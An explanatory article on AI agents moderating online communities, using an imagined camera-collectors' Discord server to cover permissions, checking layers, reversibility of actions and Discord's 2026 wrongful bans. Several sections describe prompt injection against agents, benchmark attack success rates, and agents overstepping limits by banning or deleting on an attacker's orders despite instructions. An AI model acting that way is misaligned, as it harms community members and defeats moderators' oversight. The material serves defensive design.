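# AI agents as moderators in online communities: permissions, trust and oversight

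## How online communities are moderated, and what an AI agent changes

An online community is a group of people who meet regularly in a shared space on the internet, such as a forum or a chat server. Most communities have rules, and moderation means applying them to posts and to the people who write them. Volunteers do much of this work, helped by programs that range from simple word filters to, more recently, AI agents. An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to choose actions and carry them out with tools over several steps. In a community, those actions can include deleting a message, muting its author, searching the web for background and messaging members privately.

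### Platforms, communities and moderators

An online community usually uses a platform that someone else owns. The company Discord, for example, runs a chat service where each community is called a server and has its own channels (separate rooms for separate topics), rules and moderators. Reddit hosts similarly organized discussion forums called subreddits.

Two sets of rules apply to any message, and different people enforce them. On Reddit, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), administrators employed by the company enforce the site-wide policy, while moderators, who are users, enforce the rules their own community has written. Discord's guide to automatic moderation likewise describes a server's filters as an addition to the platform's Community Guidelines. Platform staff can close an account across the whole service, while volunteer moderators can act only within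 their own community.

Rules differ most at the community level. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky, and spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members. One subreddit banned self-promotion but let members show their own projects on a "Promo Friday". A group that discussed UFOs kept a separate channel with looser rules to keep quarrels out of the rest of the community. Before deciding on a single post, moderators commonly looked at the author's profile, earlier posts and neighbouring threads, and sometimes searched the web. The sample is too small to show much about how common any one practice is, but it does show how much a moderator's decision can depend on information outside the message.

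The running example is an imaginary Discord server of 5,000 members who repair, use and trade old film cameras. Its six volunteer moderators cover the evenings and weekends between them, but on an ordinary weeknight nobody is watching from about two until seven in the morning, when members in other time zones are still talking. Discord advises in its guide that a server with several thousand members may need protection against raids, in which many accounts join to cause trouble.

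### What moderators can do

Most platforms offer moderators similar actions. Some apply to a message, some to a person, and slowing a channel affects everyone in it.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Flag | Marks a message for a moderator's attention; the message stays visible |
| Hold for review | Keeps a message out of sight until a moderator approves or rejects it |
| Remove | Takes down a message that members could already see |
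| Slow a channel | Makes everyone in the channel wait a set time between messages |
| Time out | Mutes one member for a set period; the mute ends by itself |
| Kick | Puts a member out of the community, with the option of coming back |
| Ban | Excludes a person from the community until somebody lifts the ban |

The details depend on the platform. A timeout on Discord lasts between 60 seconds and a week, according to Discord's help page, and the muted member can still read the channels. A moderator can end the timeout early. Kicks and bans look alike at first but differ in what follows. On Discord, a kicked member can rejoin, as Appuals' *Discord Kick vs Ban* explains. On Root, another chat platform, the person needs a new invitation, according to Root's *Kick or ban members*. Discord can also block a message before it appears and show its author a private notice.

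### From channel bots to language models

Programs have held moderation powers for more than thirty years. On Internet Relay Chat, a text-chat system popular in the 1990s, users ran bots, which are programs that connect to a channel and appear there as another user. Eggdrop, an early one, came out in December 1993. Such bots stayed in a channel around the clock, kept it open, prevented hostile users from taking it over and gave operator status to trusted people when they joined. To do this, a bot usually had to be an operator itself. Wikipedia's first bot followed in 2002. ClueBot NG, introduced in 2010, uses a neural network trained on past vandalism to find and undo damaging edits. Wikipedia requires approval before any bot starts work. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that anti-vandalism bots built by technically skilled Wikipedia patrollers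 also discouraged new contributors, whom the encyclopedia was trying to keep.

Reddit opened in 2005 with very little moderation and introduced volunteer moderators in 2008. Its best-known moderation program, AutoModerator, began as a third-party bot. By 2015, when nearly a hundred thousand volunteers were helping to run subreddits, Reddit had built it into the site (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024, *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*). Discord servers can install outside bots such as Mee6 and Dyno, and the company also has its own filter, AutoMod. Discord's launch post, *Meet Your Newest Community Moderator*, presented AutoMod as relief for volunteers who might otherwise burn out watching the chat by hand.

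Language models have made it easier to tailor a program to one community. Outside developers often lack the local knowledge to build the bot a community needs, and few members can write code. Kuo and colleagues built a system in which members write a bot's instructions in ordinary language, test them on invented cases and decide together whether to use them. Six Discord servers used the system for five days. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has also moved toward tools that fit individual communities. Its Perspective API, from 2017, scores comments for general qualities such as toxicity, and users often complained that it missed harms particular to their own communities. Abonizio and colleagues describe a newer Jigsaw prototype that scores comments against guidelines moderators write themselves. A server owner could in principle also connect a general-purpose agent that nobody designed for moderation.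 One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted wide attention in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and can connect to messaging apps, including Discord (Fortune, 2026).

### How much is already automatic

The largest published figures come from Reddit's transparency report for July to December 2025, whose highlights appear in an unofficial copy of the company's announcement. Users created 2.2 billion posts and comments in those six months. Moderators removed over 81 million, 68.6% of them through automated systems such as AutoModerator or moderation apps on Reddit's developer platform. People handled the remaining 25 million or so, nearly 140,000 a day.

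Many of the 81 million were routine, because Reddit's count includes posts that were off-topic or badly formatted as well as those that broke its site-wide rules. The percentage measures volume, not how many of the automatic removals were correct. Automatic removals also don't always save volunteers time. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* notes that moderators often have to review what AutoModerator has deleted or flagged and deal with the complaints that follow.

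Platform staff rely on automation too. Of the reports and flags on posts and comments that led to a review by Reddit's administrators, 86.4% came from the company's own systems before any user had complained. Automation's share was lower on a much smaller forum. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, reported that users of its own support forum flagged 2,216 items during 2025 and automation flagged 1,648, about 43% of the total. These are flags, so the figure is not directly comparable with Reddit's removals.

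Large communities still take a lot of work to run, despite automation. Bhattacharya and colleagues examined 107,006 subreddits, with 35 million comments and 700,000 moderator actions, to measure how each kind of activity grows with the number of active users. They fitted Y = Y₀N^β, where Y is the amount of activity, N is the number of active users and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, activity grows in proportion to N. For discussion and for removed comments, β was between about 1.12 and 1.18, so a community with ten times as many active users has about 13 to 15 times as many removals. For comments posted by bots, β was about 0.95, which is statistically hard to distinguish from 1.

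The paper concludes that bots keep pace with growth but do not yet offset the rising load on human moderators. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks, because the paper measures bot activity by counting the comments bots post, and AutoModerator can remove a comment without posting anything. Some of the removals the paper attributes to human discretion are probably automatic.

### Four kinds of automation

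Reddit's 68.6% figure covers very different programs, and common terms do little to distinguish them. Kuo and colleagues sometimes use "bot" and "AI agent" interchangeably, and Reddit's site rules use "app" for everything from traditional programs to AI agents. For a community deciding what to install, the label matters less than what the program takes into account and who has decided what happens next.

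Suppose a nine-day-old account posts this message, with a link, in the camera server's general channel: "Moving abroad next week, so my Leica M3 is free to whoever pays the courier." It may be a scam, with the courier fee as the bait, or the poster may be a generous newcomer who has not read the rules. Rule 4 allows offers of equipment only in the trades channel and only from people who have been members for at least 30 days.

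**A keyword rule** compares the text with a list. The camera server's list contains "free nitro", a common bait that refers to Discord's paid subscription. The Leica message doesn't match it, so it goes through. If the moderators added "free*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, Discord's AutoMod would catch the offer, but it would also catch a member's question about whether film keeps in the freezer. Discord's guide warns about such accidental matches, using the example of a filter for "cat" with an asterisk on both sides, which catches "scathing" and "locate". When moderators set up the filter, they choose whether it blocks the message, sends an alert, times out the author or does some combination of these. A keyword rule is crude, but anyone who can see the list can predict what it will do.

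**A trained classifier** learns from examples and measures how closely a new message resembles them. According to Discord's AutoMod help page, AutoMod's spam filter learned from messages that users had reported as spam. A giveaway with a link and a fee looks much like reported spam, so the filter might well block it. Rule 4 doesn't affect the result, because the training examples came from Discord at large and the filter has no access to the camera server's rules. Moderators have no list to check to see why the filter caught one message and let another pass. The filter works only in English, and Discord acknowledges that it has gaps, such as text pasted repeatedly across several channels.

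**A language model with a fixed consequence** receives the community's rule in ordinary words and judges whether a message breaks it. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, tested only this judgement. The researchers gave six models a subreddit's name, description and rules together with a comment, and asked each model to approve or remove the comment. When a model chose removal, their software also extracted the number of the broken rule. Replies that contained both answers, or no decision the software could recover, went into separate categories. *VIRENA* (2026), a platform for research on social media, also attaches consequences. The researcher writes the prompt, selects one reaction (a flag, a deletion or a warning on the screen) and sets the number of violations after which an author is banned. The model classifies each message, and ordinary software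 applies the reaction and any ban.

On the camera server, a model given rule 4 and the channel name would probably classify the Leica message as a violation. The software would then delete the message and send the standard warning, whether the author was a thief or a generous newcomer. The model could not apply the 30-day condition at all unless the software also passed on the author's join date.

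**An AI agent** starts from the same message, but it can gather more information before it acts, and it chooses its own steps instead of following a sequence written in advance. It might look up the account's age, search the server and find the same offer in three other channels within one minute, then open the link. It might also check its memory and find a note from last month about a fake courier at the same web address. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes OpenClaw's memory as a set of text files that the software refers to as it works. The agent could then delete all four copies, time out the account for a day, write to two members who had already replied and leave a report for the moderators, all at half past three in the morning. If the search had found nothing suspicious, the agent could have asked the author to wait and post in the trades channel later.

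This is much closer to what the moderators in the study by Abonizio and colleagues do when they check a profile, an earlier thread or the web, and it is the best reason to use an agent on a server while its moderators are asleep. The same freedom makes mistakes harder to foresee. A bad keyword rule fails in the same way every time until somebody edits the list. An agent might delete the Leica message on Monday and ban its author for an identical one on Tuesday, because a search returned something different or a wrong note was added to its memory in between. Moderators can limit how severely the other three kinds of automation respond through their settings, whereas an agent can do whatever its tools allow.

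## Permission: what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do

An agent's tools may let it do more than the moderators agreed to. A **permission** is a technical power to carry out a kind of action. The platform or software around the agent grants it. An **authorisation** is approval for a particular use of a permission, from someone entitled to give it. An **instruction** is text, usually in the agent's prompt, that tells the model how to behave.

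Suppose the camera server's six moderators agree that an agent may mute spammers for up to ten minutes. The moderator who installs it also gives it Discord's permission to ban, in case that proves useful later, and adds "never ban anyone" to the prompt. The agent now has permission to ban, but it has no authorisation to do so and has been instructed not to. If it sends a ban request anyway, Discord carries it out, because Discord checks the account's permissions, not the moderators' agreement or the prompt.

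Giving an agent too few permissions does less harm than giving it too many. If the moderators agree that the agent may delete spam but nobody gives it the permission, its requests fail until somebody notices and changes the setting. An unneeded permission can stay in place for months, because nothing goes wrong until the agent uses it.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

Language models usually follow their instructions, but not always. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on restricting agents through the operating system, lists planning errors, side effects of scripts and prompt injection among the causes. Prompt injection happens when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. If an agent broke the "never ban anyone" instruction only once in 10,000 messages, a server with 2,000 messages a day would still see a wrongful ban about every five days.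 A spammer can also keep trying different wordings until one works.

If the agent doesn't have the ban permission, Discord refuses its request to ban someone, whatever wording led the model to make it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) makes the same argument about any rule that software enforces outside the model: an attacker can't override the rule with a persuasive message, because the software doesn't take instructions from the conversation. The agent could still cause a ban indirectly by sending a moderator a false report, but a person would then make the decision.

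Many agents in use rely on the prompt anyway. In Serafim's *Discord Community Moderator*, a published template for a moderation agent, the prompt includes the line "Never delete messages autonomously." The template's settings ("always_allow") let the model use every tool on its Discord connection without asking anyone. If those tools include deletion and the bot's account has permission to delete messages, that line is the only thing preventing the agent from deleting members' messages.

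Commercial products often work this way too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 14 policy layers in existing products and finds that 5 depend on the model obeying its prompt, while none of the academic proposals it covers do. It also finds that ordinary users are mostly limited to writing rules in plain language, while more reliable enforcement requires programming skills or administrator rights. A volunteer who owns a Discord server is better placed than most users, because they can remove an agent's ban permission from an administrator's settings page without writing code.

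Instructions are still useful for guidance that permissions can't express, such as "be patient with newcomers". A model also wastes less time on requests that will fail if its instructions state its limits.

### How platforms divide up the powers

Discord grants permissions through roles. Every account with a role such as "Moderator", including a bot, gets that role's permissions. Discord's developer page *Permissions* lists separate permissions for kicking members, banning them, timing them out and deleting other people's messages (Manage Messages). A community can therefore let an agent time people out without letting it ban anyone.

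Discord determines what an account can do in a channel by first adding together the permissions from all its roles, including the basic role that every member has. Removing the ban permission from an agent's main role therefore doesn't stop it from banning members if another of its roles includes that permission. Discord then applies the channel's own exceptions, which can add or remove permissions for a role or a single member. Moderators can use these exceptions to let an agent delete messages in the general channel but nowhere else.

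The Administrator permission overrides all of this, because it includes every other permission and ignores the channel exceptions. Giving it to a bot makes the separate settings for bans and timeouts pointless, though it is tempting because no request will then fail for lack of a permission. Some smaller permissions become more powerful in combination. According to Discord, a program with both Kick Members and Manage Server can normally start a "prune", which removes inactive members in bulk. By default, a prune does not remove anyone with a role. If most of the camera server's 5,000 members have no special role, one request could remove hundreds of them.

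Discord also ranks roles, and a bot can kick or ban only people whose highest role is below its own. An agent ranked below the moderators therefore cannot ban them. Discord's developer page does not mention timeouts in this rule, but they appear to follow it too. The guide to discord.js, a programming library for Discord bots, lists acting on a member with an equal or higher role among the causes of a refused request. Timeouts also fail on anyone with the Administrator permission. Discord's page limits the ranking to a few named actions, and deleting messages is not one of them, so an agent with Manage Messages can delete posts by moderators who rank above it.

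Letting an agent manage roles is also risky. Serafim's template mutes people by giving them a "Muted" role, but the prompt has no step for removing it, so the mute lasts until a person ends it. To assign roles, the agent needs the Manage Roles permission, which lets it give out any role ranked below its own. Discord's timeout ends automatically and doesn't require that permission.

Matrix, a chat network made up of many independently run servers, gives each user a number, called a power level, instead of a list of permissions. According to *Community Moderation*, a guide on the project's website, ordinary users have power level 0, moderators 50 and administrators 100. At 50, a person can delete others' messages and remove people from a room, temporarily or permanently. At 100, they can also block entire servers and promote others. Under these defaults, any agent that can remove people temporarily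 can also remove them permanently.

The guide tells communities to give Mjolnir, a moderation bot, level 100. It warns that the bot then becomes the de facto owner of the rooms and that anyone with access to the bot also has level 100 there. Mjolnir follows typed commands, but if a community connected a language model to an account with the same level, one bad decision by the model could affect every room the account protects.

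In the forum software Discourse, an administrator chooses which tools each agent has and which groups of members can use the agent, according to Discourse's *AI bot* guide, last edited in March 2026. The tools include flagging a post, closing or deleting a topic and slowing a discussion down. A cautious community can give an agent the flagging tool without the deleting tool. The list has no tool for suspending a member, but administrators can add their own tools. A separate setting holds certain actions until a person approves them. The guide mentions no limit on how many topics an agent with the deleting tool may delete.

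### What OpenClaw leaves off

A general-purpose agent has its own permission settings in addition to the platform's. OpenClaw's documentation for release 2026.6.9 sorts its Discord actions into groups, each of which is on or off by default. The moderation group, which covers timeouts, kicks and bans, is off, as is the group for managing roles. The messages group, which includes deletion, is on. A new installation therefore has the tool for deleting messages but not the one for timeouts, even though many communities would consider a ten-minute timeout milder than a deletion.

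Discord's permissions make this less dangerous. OpenClaw's setup guide, *Discord*, recommends that the bot start with permission to view channels, read their history, and send messages, links and files. With only those permissions, the agent can delete its own messages but nobody else's. An owner who wants it to moderate has to change settings in both OpenClaw and Discord, and a mistake in one is harmless as long as the other still blocks the action.

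OpenClaw's switches are easier to get around than Discord's permissions. When its command features are on, OpenClaw by default accepts configuration changes from chat, so a community that relies on the moderation switch should also turn off configuration from chat. Add-ons can also bypass the switch. Implexa's *Discord Admin Plugin* gives OpenClaw 22 administrative actions, including kicks and bans. It connects to Discord separately with the bot's token, the password for its account, so OpenClaw's switch probably doesn't affect it. Discord's permissions still apply because the plugin uses the same account.

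### Least privilege and its limit

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. It limits the damage if the model makes a mistake, a member tricks it, or somebody steals the agent's token. For the camera server's agent, the rule excludes Administrator, Manage Server, Manage Roles, and the permissions to kick and ban.

The remaining permissions are still broader than what the moderators agreed to. Discord's help page gives one week as the longest timeout, but a program can set one of up to 28 days, according to *ModifyGuildMember*, a reference page for Discordeno, another programming library. The same permission covers every length up to that maximum, so an agent that the moderators trust with ten-minute timeouts can silence someone for 28 days.

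Suppose the moderators allow the agent to flag messages, hold them for review and time members out for at most ten minutes. It may issue no more than twelve timeouts an hour, and it has no power over moderators. Discord can enforce only some of these rules. The rest need a checking layer, a program between the model and the platform that examines each request before passing it on.

| What the moderators want | What Discord's permissions do | What the checking layer must do |
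|---|---|---|
| Flag messages | Let the agent post in the moderators' private channel | Nothing more |
| Hold messages | Offer no "hold" permission, only deletion | Save a copy for the moderators before deleting the original |
| Time out for ten minutes at most | Allow any length up to 28 days | Refuse anything longer |
| Twelve timeouts an hour | Set no such cap | Keep count and refuse the thirteenth |
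| No power over moderators | Block bans and probably timeouts through role order | Refuse to hold a moderator's message |
| No kicks or bans | Block both if the agent lacks the permissions | Nothing more |

To hold a message, the agent needs the Manage Messages permission, which also lets it delete messages. The layer can limit this by giving the model a "hold" tool that always copies a message before removing it, and no separate tool for deletion.

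The cap of twelve ten-minute timeouts an hour would still let the agent mute one member continuously from two until seven in the morning, since that takes only six timeouts an hour. The moderators should add a limit for each member, such as two timeouts a night. They should also count timeouts over the previous sixty minutes instead of by the clock, or the agent could issue twelve just before three o'clock and twelve more just after. With both limits, the worst the agent could do in an hour is mute twelve people for ten minutes each.

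The cap also limits the agent's response to a raid. If forty accounts raid the server at three in the morning, the agent can mute twelve of them before it has to stop and alert someone. The moderators may decide to raise the cap for accounts that joined within the last hour.

### How a checking layer works

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one such layer in detail. An agent affects the outside world through tool calls, each of which has a name and some arguments, such as "time out, this member, ten minutes". Progent compares every call with a list of rules before it runs. In a slightly simplified version of its notation, the camera server's rule for timeouts would be:

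```
allow time_out when minutes <= 10
                and not (member in moderators)
```

The program first finds the rules for the tool being called. It applies any rules that forbid the call, then any that allow it, and blocks the call if no rule matches. If the agent asks for forty minutes, no rule matches, so the call never reaches Discord. The agent normally gets an error that gives the reason, and can then try ten minutes or flag the message instead. An operator can also set the program to stop the agent or refer the call to a person. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

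A permission check needs to look at a tool's arguments as well as its name. For example, cappylab documents a Discord tool that lets an agent time a member out, change their nickname or replace all their roles, depending on the arguments. Blocking the tool would also block timeouts, but allowing it without checking the arguments would let the agent change roles if its account has the permission. A tool that can only issue timeouts is safer and easier to write rules for.

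Progent's rules cannot express the whole grant because they compare arguments with fixed values and cannot track time or keep count. Discord expects the end of a timeout as a date and time, so the ten-minute rule works only if the tool takes a number of minutes and converts it. The hourly cap needs a few lines of ordinary code to keep count. *Agentao* (2026) describes a more flexible design in which the decision can also depend on the current state of the run, which could include such a count. The system allows each call, denies it or asks a person. Certain safety checks come before the ordinary rules, so a carelessly broad rule cannot override them.

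Much of Progent deals with changing tasks, a problem that a moderation agent mostly avoids. A personal assistant gets a different task every hour, so Progent has a language model write rules for each task and revise them as the work goes on. A separate program checks whether each revision would permit anything that the old rules blocked. If it would, the revision needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. In its developers' tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could still lead the system to relax its rules. The approval step guards against this only if the approver refuses bad requests. The camera server's agent does the same job every night, so its moderators can write the rules once and leave revision switched off.

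The layer also has to be the agent's only route to Discord. *ActPlane* points out that checks on tool calls miss actions an agent takes indirectly, for example through a script it wrote earlier. If OpenClaw can run commands on its owner's computer and find the bot's token there, it can contact Discord directly and skip the layer. The layer should therefore keep the token where the agent cannot read it. If the layer crashes, it should block all the agent's actions, which would leave the server no worse off than before it had an agent.

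### What the layers cost and what they prevent

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack (a workplace chat service) and office work such as email. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and researchers count how often the agent carries them out. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and found that Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks. In that test, they automatically approved every request to loosen the rules, to imitate a careless user. With rules written at the start and never revised, which are closest to what the camera server needs, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every request to loosen them, no attack succeeded.

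A model that ignores many attacks by itself can make a weak enforcement layer look good. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. Its enforcement layer let only 18 attacks succeed in 609 combinations of task and attack, or about 3%. This test is more useful for a moderation agent because it shows what happens after the model has failed.

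*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. It includes results for the Slack tasks, the closest of the four groups to a chat server. Without protection, attacks on those tasks succeeded 70.5% of the time with one model and 59.0% with another. With the checks in place, none of the attacks that the benchmark counts led to a harmful action on those tasks. The researchers also found harm that the benchmark doesn't count. In nine cases in the office tasks, the agent deleted something on an attacker's orders. In the banking tasks, some payments went to the wrong recipient because the attacker had chosen one the user already paid.

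These failures are few, but they matter for moderation. An office assistant rarely needs to delete things for strangers, so a strict rule can block most such requests. A moderation agent's job is to hold messages and mute people, often because another member has complained. If someone tricks it into muting a rival for ten minutes, the request fits every rule in the camera server's grant. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, as well as attacks on what the agent writes, such as a false accusation in a public channel. A checking layer can limit how long a mute lasts and how many people it affects, but it cannot determine whether the person deserved it.

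Stricter designs block more attacks but suit moderation poorly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo, one of which refuses consequential actions once the agent has read material from an untrusted source. On a public chat server, nearly everything the agent reads is untrusted, so this policy would stop it from moderating. CaMeL, another strict design, plans the agent's steps from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence them. It completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). An unprotected agent fails some tasks too, so the protection lowers the completion rate by at most 23 percentage points. The drop would probably be larger for a moderation agent, because it often has to read a message before it can tell what to do next.

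The added computing time is small by comparison. *ActPlane* adds 1.9% to the running time of typical agent tasks. Using a second language model as the checker costs more because, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes, every decision uses paid computing time. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reduces that expense by checking every call with ordinary code and sending only the suspicious ones to a model.

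For a volunteer team, writing the rules is likely to be harder than paying for the checks. *ToolGuardian* points out that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. If a moderator types 100 instead of 10 for the maximum number of minutes, the layer will consistently allow timeouts of up to 100 minutes. Rules that are too tight can make an agent so much less useful that developers switch the protection off entirely, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* warns. The camera server's moderators can catch both kinds of mistake by using a test account to check that a ten-minute timeout works, that an eleven-minute one fails and that a thirteenth timeout within an hour also fails.

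## Reversibility: which actions can be undone

The checking layer limits what the camera server's agent can do, but the agent can still make mistakes within those limits. The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether the moderators can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to use a tool doesn't show whether anyone can reverse an error made with it.

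An action is **reversible** if somebody can fully undo its effects with little effort or expense. It is **recoverable at a cost** if somebody can restore most of what it took away, but only with a lot of work, time or money. It is **irreversible** if nobody can restore what matters, or if doing so would take more time or money than anyone will spend. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible when the cost of making up for it is prohibitive. Reposting 300 deleted messages by hand, for example, may well be too much work for six volunteers.

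These classes have no sharp boundaries, and *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing risky tool calls, gives each action a score instead of a yes or no. *Revisable by Design* also separates the agent's own state from the state of the world. An operator can always delete text from what the model reads, but if the agent has already banned a member because of that text, the ban stays in place.

Reversibility is different from severity, which is how much harm an action does while its effects last. If the agent locks every channel on the camera server for ten minutes, all 5,000 members can't use the server, but a moderator can unlock the channels, and there is almost no lasting effect. If the agent instead quotes one line of a member's private message in the general channel, the harm may be slight, but nobody can make the readers forget it.

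### What reversal restores

The table applies the definitions to Discord, where a deleted message doesn't come back.

| Action | Class | What reversal restores | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a message | Reversible if the moderators release the copy soon | The text and pictures | The message's place in the conversation |
| Remove a message | Recoverable at a cost with a copy, otherwise irreversible | The text and pictures, as a new post | Reactions, and the replies it would have drawn |
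| Time out | Reversible | The ability to speak | What the member would have said meanwhile |
| Ban | Recoverable at a cost | The right to rejoin | Time away, or a member who never returns |
| Ban with message deletion | Partly irreversible | The right to rejoin | The member's recent messages, and the sense of other people's replies to them |
| Delete a channel | Irreversible | An empty channel with the same name | Every message in it |
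| Change a role | Reversible if somebody recorded the old roles | The old permissions | Secrecy of anything the person read with the wrong role |
| Disclose private information | Irreversible | Nothing, though deleting the post stops new readers | Secrecy from those who have read it |
| Accuse someone publicly | Recoverable at a cost, at best | The record, through a correction | Reputation among people who miss the correction |

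A Discord ban request can also delete up to seven days of the person's posts, or none if the value is set to zero. The same permission covers bans with and without deletion. A moderator can lift either kind of ban, but this doesn't restore deleted posts, which might include the server's only instructions for replacing a particular shutter spring.

Waghmare and Sufi allow for this by rating tools according to their arguments as well as their names. They sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. The tools came from 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Many had labels from their developers, which disagreed with the researchers' draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, about a quarter. The draft ratings are uncertain too, since they matched only 75 of the 148 ratings that one reviewer approved with AI assistance. A moderation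 team would do better to try the action on a test account, undo it and see what is missing.

The same researchers also experimented with files, databases and web browsers, and found that recovery depended on what somebody had saved beforehand and what had changed since. Time matters in moderation as well. The newcomer who offered a free Leica M3 was moving abroad the following week. If the agent holds the offer at three in the morning and a moderator releases it at seven, the newcomer has probably lost nothing. Ten days later, the moderator can still release the same text, but the newcomer will have left the country.

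### Counting member-hours

A simple way to compare mistakes is to multiply the number of members affected by the time until the effect ends:

**member-hours = members affected × hours until reversal**

If an agent wrongly times out 100 members for ten minutes each, they lose about 17 hours of access in total (100 × 1/6). If it wrongly bans ten members and the moderators lift the bans after three days, those members lose 720 hours in total (10 × 72). The bans take away more than forty times as much access as the timeouts, although an error count would make the timeouts look ten times worse.

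The cap on timeouts also limits how many member-hours the camera server's agent can wrongly take away overnight. It can issue twelve ten-minute timeouts an hour, or at most sixty between two and seven in the morning. If all sixty are wrong, members lose ten hours in total. A single wrongful ban takes away more than that if it lasts until the following afternoon.

Counting member-hours gives everyone's time equal weight, which can be misleading. PC Gamer reported that Discord locked Katherine Baskin, a community manager for the game Helldivers 2, out of her account for over 40 hours for sending too many private messages too fast. That counts as about 40 member-hours, but her server had more than 400,000 members and she received hundreds of messages a day about support and moderation, so many other people probably waited for answers.

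The count also stops when a moderator lifts the ban, even if the member has found another community by then. Moderators should therefore note next to the total whatever they couldn't restore, such as "720 member-hours, two members did not return, 45 messages lost".

### Discord's wrongful bans of 2026

In July 2026, Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts since May. The bans applied to the whole platform, so moderators of individual servers could not lift them.

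In a statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, wrote that the bug had banned about 200 users over the previous weekend for "grid-like images" and about 8,000 more since May for other harmless images. The grids included chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens. Discord's support account gave a slightly higher total of around 8,200 accounts up to the week before, plus the 200 from the weekend. By Vishnevskiy's account, grids explain only the last 200 or so bans, though some coverage, including PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026), attributed all of them to grids.

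Discord checks uploaded images for similarities to known harmful material. PetaPixel describes perceptual hashing, a common technique for this. A program turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on how bright it is compared with its neighbours. An image reduced this way could easily resemble a chessboard. In its statement, Discord mentions only "similarity matching", so its use of perceptual hashing is a plausible guess.

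False matches are normal in such a system, so Discord's software was supposed to pause an account's uploads while a member of staff looked at the image. If the image was harmless, the pause would end. Because of the bug, the software banned the account instead. Staff reviewed and cleared accounts, according to Discord, but the bans stayed in place.

LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* says that the glitch bypassed human review. Discord says the accounts were banned before the review and stayed banned after reviewers cleared them. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the same bug" that caused the bans also prevented them from being lifted automatically. If Discord's version is right, more reviewers would not have helped, because the reviewers reached the correct decision and the software failed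 to carry it out.

Users found the error. Windows Central traces the controversy to a post by the user tallcowyt, who said that any image of a square grid could lead to a permanent ban. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the problem had affected people since at least May but got the company's attention only after the 200 bans in one weekend. That number was not unusually high. If the earlier 8,200 bans began on the first of May, they averaged nearly 130 a day, compared with about 100 a day that weekend. The grid bans probably attracted attention because users could see what the banned images had in common.

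Discord fixed the bug and said it had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central noted that X users disputed this in a community note on the company's post. Lifting a ban also doesn't undo all its effects. Dellinger reports that one user said Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material. Anyone who heard of that accusation may not have heard that it was false.

As far as Discord's statements show, no AI agent was involved, and Dellinger observes that the company seemed to avoid the term "AI". The case is still relevant to agents because the failure was in the software that applied and lifted the penalties. Even an agent that judged every image correctly could cause the same problem if its request for a temporary restriction produced a ban.

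### When nobody notices

Discord could lift the bans once it knew about them, but that didn't help the people locked out before then. If the 8,200 bans were spread evenly through May and June and lasted until early July, they would have averaged about a month, or 720 hours, for a total of roughly 5.9 million member-hours of lost access. The 200 weekend bans, if they lasted three days at most, would total no more than 14,400. These figures are rough because some people may have got their accounts back earlier, but most of the difference per person comes from how long the error went unnoticed.

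A wrongly banned member stays locked out until somebody notices the error, a moderator looks into it, and the platform reverses the ban. A timeout ends even if none of this happens, so the member can lose no more than its length, but a ban can last indefinitely. If an agent wrongly bans ten members and seven of them complain and return after three days, those seven lose 504 member-hours in total. The three who don't complain lose another 72 every day. After thirty days the total is 2,664 member-hours, of which 2,160 were lost by the three who never complained.

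A ban also makes complaining harder, because it removes the member from the place where the moderators are. In *Banned/Kicked from the Aseprite Discord for no reason*, Coldsteak describes replying with a picture of a cat to a message sent to everyone on the server. Moments later the server disappeared from Coldsteak's list, and they couldn't rejoin. Coldsteak asked about it on a separate forum for Aseprite, a drawing program, and somebody lifted the ban. Coldsteak guessed that other people had been spamming and that the moderators, or their software, had caught the wrong person. It's unclear whether a human or a program made the mistake, but the correction depended on having a second place to ask, and a member who cared less about the server might not have looked for one.

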